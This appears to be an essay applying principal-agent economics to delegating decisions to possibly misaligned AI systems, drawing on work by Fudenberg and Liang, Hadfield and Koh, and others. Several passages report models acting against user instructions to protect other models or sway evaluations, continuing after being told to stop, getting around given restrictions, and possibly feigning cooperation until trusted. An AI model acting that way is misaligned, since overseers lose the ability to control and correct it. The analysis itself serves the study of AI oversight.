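*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews the evidence on whether AI systems behave like the agents in economic models. In several experiments, language models made choices consistent with maximizing expected utility. But other researchers question whether the models' preferences are stable, and Hadfield and Koh consider the evidence insufficient. They also cite tests of economic reasoning in which the best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing. Current systems are far more capable, so those scores are a poor guide to their abilities, but a capable system can still have preferences that change with the wording of a question.

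Permitted sets with gaps rely heavily on the agent choosing predictably. In the branch with five levels of demand, a list of five budgets gives head office its first best because the manager always picks the budget nearest to their favourite. If the manager picked at random from the list one time in ten, the loss would rise from zero to 0.025.

Better reasoning makes a system's choices more predictable if its aims are stable. It also makes the system better at finding actions that the principal forgot to forbid. Progress in AI may therefore strengthen the premise that the agent chooses the best action, while weakening the premises that the principal can enforce limits and knows which actions are available.

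### Two disagreements with different remedies

In the lending model, the regulator disagrees with the developer of the scoring function, and the function does what its developer wants. An AI agent may also have aims that differ from its developer's. Anthropic gives examples from simulated deployments in which models acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague.

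Suppose a developer wants an action that is higher than the overseer's ideal by b, and the system misses the developer's target by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ². The overseer's expected loss is then

b² + σ².

The developer's own loss is σ², so it has a reason of its own to improve its control over the system, but no reason to reduce b. If b and σ are both 0.1, the overseer loses 0.02, and she would still lose 0.01 if the developer had perfect control. Penalties can change what the developer asks for, but they cannot remove the rest of the loss unless the developer knows how to train the system to comply.

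The two disagreements can also offset each other. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude kept raising the alarm after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The developer loses control when this happens, but a regulator might welcome it and would then be worse off if the developer made the system more obedient. The researchers constructed the scenario, so it does not show how often such conflicts would arise in practice.

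When a regulator fixes a summary of the scoring function, as in the lending model, it corrects the part it can see, whichever disagreement caused the error. But the regulator allowed a complex function partly because it could predict the hidden part from the lender's aims. That prediction fails if training produces a function that the lender did not want either.

### An adviser who may be friendly or hostile

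Fudenberg and Liang drop the assumption of a known bias. In their model, the AI system's aims are either the same as the designer's or the opposite, and the designer cannot tell which. She controls only which patient attributes the system may use in its report.

The designer knows from past data what share of patients need treatment. She also knows how common each value of the new attribute is, but not how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The system reports how likely patients with each value are to need treatment, and she treats those for whom the reported probability is at least one half. The report has to agree with both facts she knows.

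In their example, 40% of patients need a treatment. The designer's payoff is zero if she reveals nothing. If she reveals an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, her payoff is 0.4 if the system is friendly and −0.6 if a hostile system leads her to treat the wrong group.

The designer can choose an attribute that singles out a smaller group. Each attribute has a best case, in which the system is friendly and the attribute is as useful as possible, and a worst case, in which the system is hostile and the facts also favour deception. Fudenberg and Liang look for the efficient frontier, the set of combinations where the designer cannot improve one case without worsening the other.

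### Why rare groups limit the harm

When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the frontier is a straight line. If an attribute singles out a share q of patients, and q is no larger than the share who need treatment, its best case is q and its worst case is −q.

Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10%. She can reveal an attribute that 10% of patients have. To get the other 90% treated, a hostile system would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 45% of all patients, but she knows the true figure is 30%. She could also reveal several rarer attributes, as long as the groups with those attributes add up to no more than 10% of patients.

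This limit holds even if the system secretly obtains forbidden data, because Fudenberg and Liang already assume that a hostile system has full information. The harm is limited because the designer chooses the treatment herself, based only on the attributes she selected. The limit would no longer hold if the system could order treatments directly.

Each additional percentage point of patients that the designer exposes to the system's advice adds 0.01 to the best case and subtracts 0.01 from the worst. If she weights the two cases by the probability that the system is friendly or hostile, she should expose all patients when the chance of hostility is below one half, and none otherwise. A designer who wants to limit the worst case, like the one with the 10% limit, has a reason to expose only some patients.

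### The hedge for evenly balanced groups

When between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment, a hostile system can mislead in more ways, because it can get either the smaller or the larger group treated. If 40% need treatment, it can do this when the smaller group contains at least 20% of patients. The larger group then contains at most 80%, so the system can report that half of that group needs treatment without contradicting the known 40% rate.

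If the designer singles out slightly fewer than 20% of patients, this lie is no longer possible. The worst case is then about −0.2 and the best case about 0.2. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point. Switching to the attribute that singles out 40% of patients raises the best case by 0.2 but lowers the worst case by 0.4. This is worthwhile only if the chance that the system is hostile is below one third.

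| Patients who need treatment | Full trust: worst and best case | Hedge: worst and best case | Trust fully if the chance of hostility is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.25 and 0.25 | Not needed | 50% |
| 35% | −0.65 and 0.35 | −0.30 and 0.30 | 12.5% |
| 40% | −0.60 and 0.40 | −0.20 and 0.20 | 33% |
| 48% | −0.52 and 0.48 | −0.04 and 0.04 | 48% |

In every row, the designer should withhold the attribute if the chance of hostility is above one half. Hedging is most attractive when the share is just above one third. At 35%, shrinking the group to just under 30% of patients gives up only 0.05 in the best case and avoids more than half of the worst-case loss. At 48%, a safe attribute can single out only 4% of patients, so hedging is little better than ignoring the system.

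(For attributes that single out a share q between 20% and 40%, Fudenberg and Liang give a worst case of −(1 − q) in the 40% example. This is too pessimistic, because only 60% of patients can receive a treatment they do not need. The correct figure is −(0.2 + q), which does not change the frontier.)

A hospital with several groups of patients can decide separately for each. In another of the paper's examples, 65% of one group and 52% of another need treatment, while in every other group the share is below a third or above two thirds. Without advice, the hospital would treat everyone in these two groups, so the system can only change the outcome there by exempting patients from treatment. When the chance that the system is hostile reaches 12.5%, the hospital should first hedge in the 65% group by letting the system exempt no more than 30% of those patients. When the chance reaches about 48%,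 it should also hedge in the 52% group, with a limit of 4%. At 50%, it should stop using the system in all groups.

### What the designer knows about the attribute

The limit of one half comes from pairing a friendly system with a useful attribute and a hostile system with the worst possible facts. Suppose instead that 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute marks 25% of patients. It is equally likely to mark exactly those who need treatment or to be unrelated to who needs it.

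A friendly system is worth 0.25 if the attribute is useful and nothing if it is irrelevant, or 0.125 on average. A hostile system can do no damage if the attribute is useful, since the marked patients are the only ones it could get treated. If the attribute is irrelevant, it can get them all treated when only a quarter need it, for a payoff of −0.125. Its average payoff is −0.0625, so the designer should use the attribute if the chance of hostility is below two thirds. Her decision can therefore depend as much on how likely she thinks the attribute is to be useful as on how likely she thinks the system is to be hostile.

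Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer choose attributes with limited predictive power. When at most a third of patients need treatment, a designer who is moderately worried about hostility does best with an attribute that can prove a patient needs treatment but cannot prove the opposite. For example, some patterns of irregular heartbeat might prove that a patient needs an operation, even though no pattern rules out the need for one.

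With 25% of patients needing treatment and an even chance of hostility, the best such attribute singles out about 13% of patients. If the system is friendly, all of them need treatment, and the payoff is 0.134. If it is hostile, at least 13% of them need treatment, because the attribute cannot identify a group with less need, and the payoff is −0.098. The designer gains 0.018 on average, whereas she would gain nothing with an unrestricted choice of predictive power at the extremes. She can benefit from some use of the system until the chance of hostility reaches two thirds, but she has to be sure of the limits on what the attribute can predict before she knows what it predicts.

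The model covers one decision, with a system that is either entirely friendly or entirely hostile. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated use to future work. They describe a complementary approach by Chen and colleagues, in which the principal tests the system without revealing which tasks are tests. This approach requires that the system cannot recognize a test. If the system also has imperfect recall and the principal can run enough tests, she gets her first-best outcome, because a misaligned system either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection.

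### Delegating everything or only some things

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* models a principal who assigns probabilities to what the system believes and wants, instead of considering only a best and a worst case. The paper considers the system's accuracy, its alignment with her values, and its reach, meaning the range of problems and actions open to it.

Suppose first that the principal and the system share the same values. The principal will delegate every possible decision only if she totally trusts the system's estimates. Total trust means that if she learned that the system's estimate of some quantity is at least t, her own estimate would be at least t too. The paper takes this result from Dorst and colleagues.

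The condition is stricter if the system's values may differ from the principal's. Under some technical assumptions, the principal delegates every decision only if learning exactly what the system believes and wants would lead her to share its preferences. The branch manager would fail this test, because in years when the useful amount is 500,000 euros, the manager prefers a budget of 600,000. Head office would therefore not delegate a choice between those two amounts that arises only in such years. It still gains a lot by delegating the budget in general, because the manager's knowledge outweighs the bias on average.

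Delegating a narrow class of decisions requires much less agreement. In the paper's example, a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely will face a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The system puts the chance of rain at 60% whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it will not. Whatever the price, delegating is never worse for her than deciding alone, even though she would correct the system's estimates if she saw them. At a price of 0.5, the system accepts exactly the bets that win. At 0.9, it always refuses, although a principal who saw the 60% estimate would know that rain was certain and would want to accept.

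Delegation can be worthwhile when the agent has access to better options, even if neither party is better informed. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice can access only three boxes with uncertain prizes, while Bob can access those three and two better ones. Each is given one of their boxes at random and may open it or leave it. Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.9, so Alice gains by delegating if Bob charges less than 1.23.

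By the score that the paper uses for this comparison, delegating is worthwhile for Alice at any fee up to 1.46. That limit is too high because the score counts missed prizes as losses, even in a box that both parties are right to leave closed because it is bad on average. If she followed the score and delegated at a fee of 1.3, she would be slightly worse off. This error arises only when the two parties face different sets of problems. When they face the same set, the paper's simpler measure of loss ranks decision rules correctly.

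The paper treats a wider set of actions as a possible reason to delegate, but a wider set can also contain much worse outcomes. Alice would gain from delegating even to a Bob who tried to harm her if his worst option were better for her than the best of her own. But if some of his boxes held large losses, the additional options would make a hostile Bob more dangerous. A principal can make this comparison only if she has a reasonable idea of what the agent's additional actions are, and Anthropic did not have one in the September incidents.

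She can learn some of this from experience. In the paper's preliminary simulations, the principal repeatedly chooses between delegating and deciding alone, and a standard learning algorithm usually settles on the better choice. By the paper's own account, trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The simulated agents behave the same way throughout, so the results would not apply to a system that cooperated only until it had gained the principal's trust. For a single high-stakes decision, limiting how many people the system's advice can affect requires less knowledge of the system than estimating all these probabilities.

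### Objectives as incomplete contracts

In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that telling an AI system what to do is hard in a similar way to writing a complete contract. As Hadfield and Koh restate the argument, a developer who trains a system with rewards has to specify which outcomes are better in every situation the system may face. Nobody can do that, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency. Training still produces a system that pursues some objective, and the developer cannot be sure it is the intended one.

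Contracts between people have gaps too, but customs, professional norms and courts fill many of them. An employee sent to fetch a box does not need a clause requiring them to walk around a child standing in the way. An AI system will do the same only if it learned to in training.

One example of a badly filled gap comes from work by Betley and colleagues, cited by Hadfield and Koh. Training a language model to write insecure code also led it to give murderous advice about a marital problem, although nothing in the training was about marriage. The developers changed the model's behaviour in one area without knowing how this would affect its behaviour elsewhere.

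Uncertainty about how an agent fills gaps makes longer contracts worthwhile. In Battigalli and Maggi's airport example, suppose each sentence costs 40 euros and the agent would make the right decision 95% of the time without instructions. Writing nothing is worth 950 euros, while writing the contingent clause about red bags is worth 920. If the principal instead thinks the agent is equally likely to be right 95% or 55% of the time, writing nothing is worth 750 euros on average, so she should write the clause.

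More detailed instructions solve only part of the problem. According to the PyTorchKR summary, Anthropic thinks its evaluations could have specified the target, the allowed actions and the network limits more clearly. But Anthropic also notes that users give AI systems ambiguous tasks every day, so it combines clearer instructions with training and automated filters.

A system that gets each of a person's preferences almost right can still make poor choices when many preferences matter. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population, but they represent their owners with small errors. When compatibility depends on enough characteristics, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on their clones.

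People can sometimes benefit from a gap between what they want and what their AI systems choose. In work by Dai and Koh, systematic mistakes by AI shoppers can lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off. A principal may also want a biased agent to bargain for her, since an agent who is less eager for a deal can get better terms. Hadfield and Koh write that people could in principle choose an AI agent's preferences fairly flexibly for this purpose. Developers would need to know which preferences their training produces, and Hadfield and Koh say that developers currently do not know this.

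Hadfield and Koh treat how a system handles gaps as a design choice, and ask when it should fill them and when it should defer to a person. Deferring takes time and gives up some of the benefit of delegation, so a system that asked about everything would be of little use. In most of the cases in Anthropic's October report, however, Claude could not finish the task within the limits it had been given. Stopping to ask at that point would only have delayed the task, and the developer would not have needed to foresee each way around the restriction.
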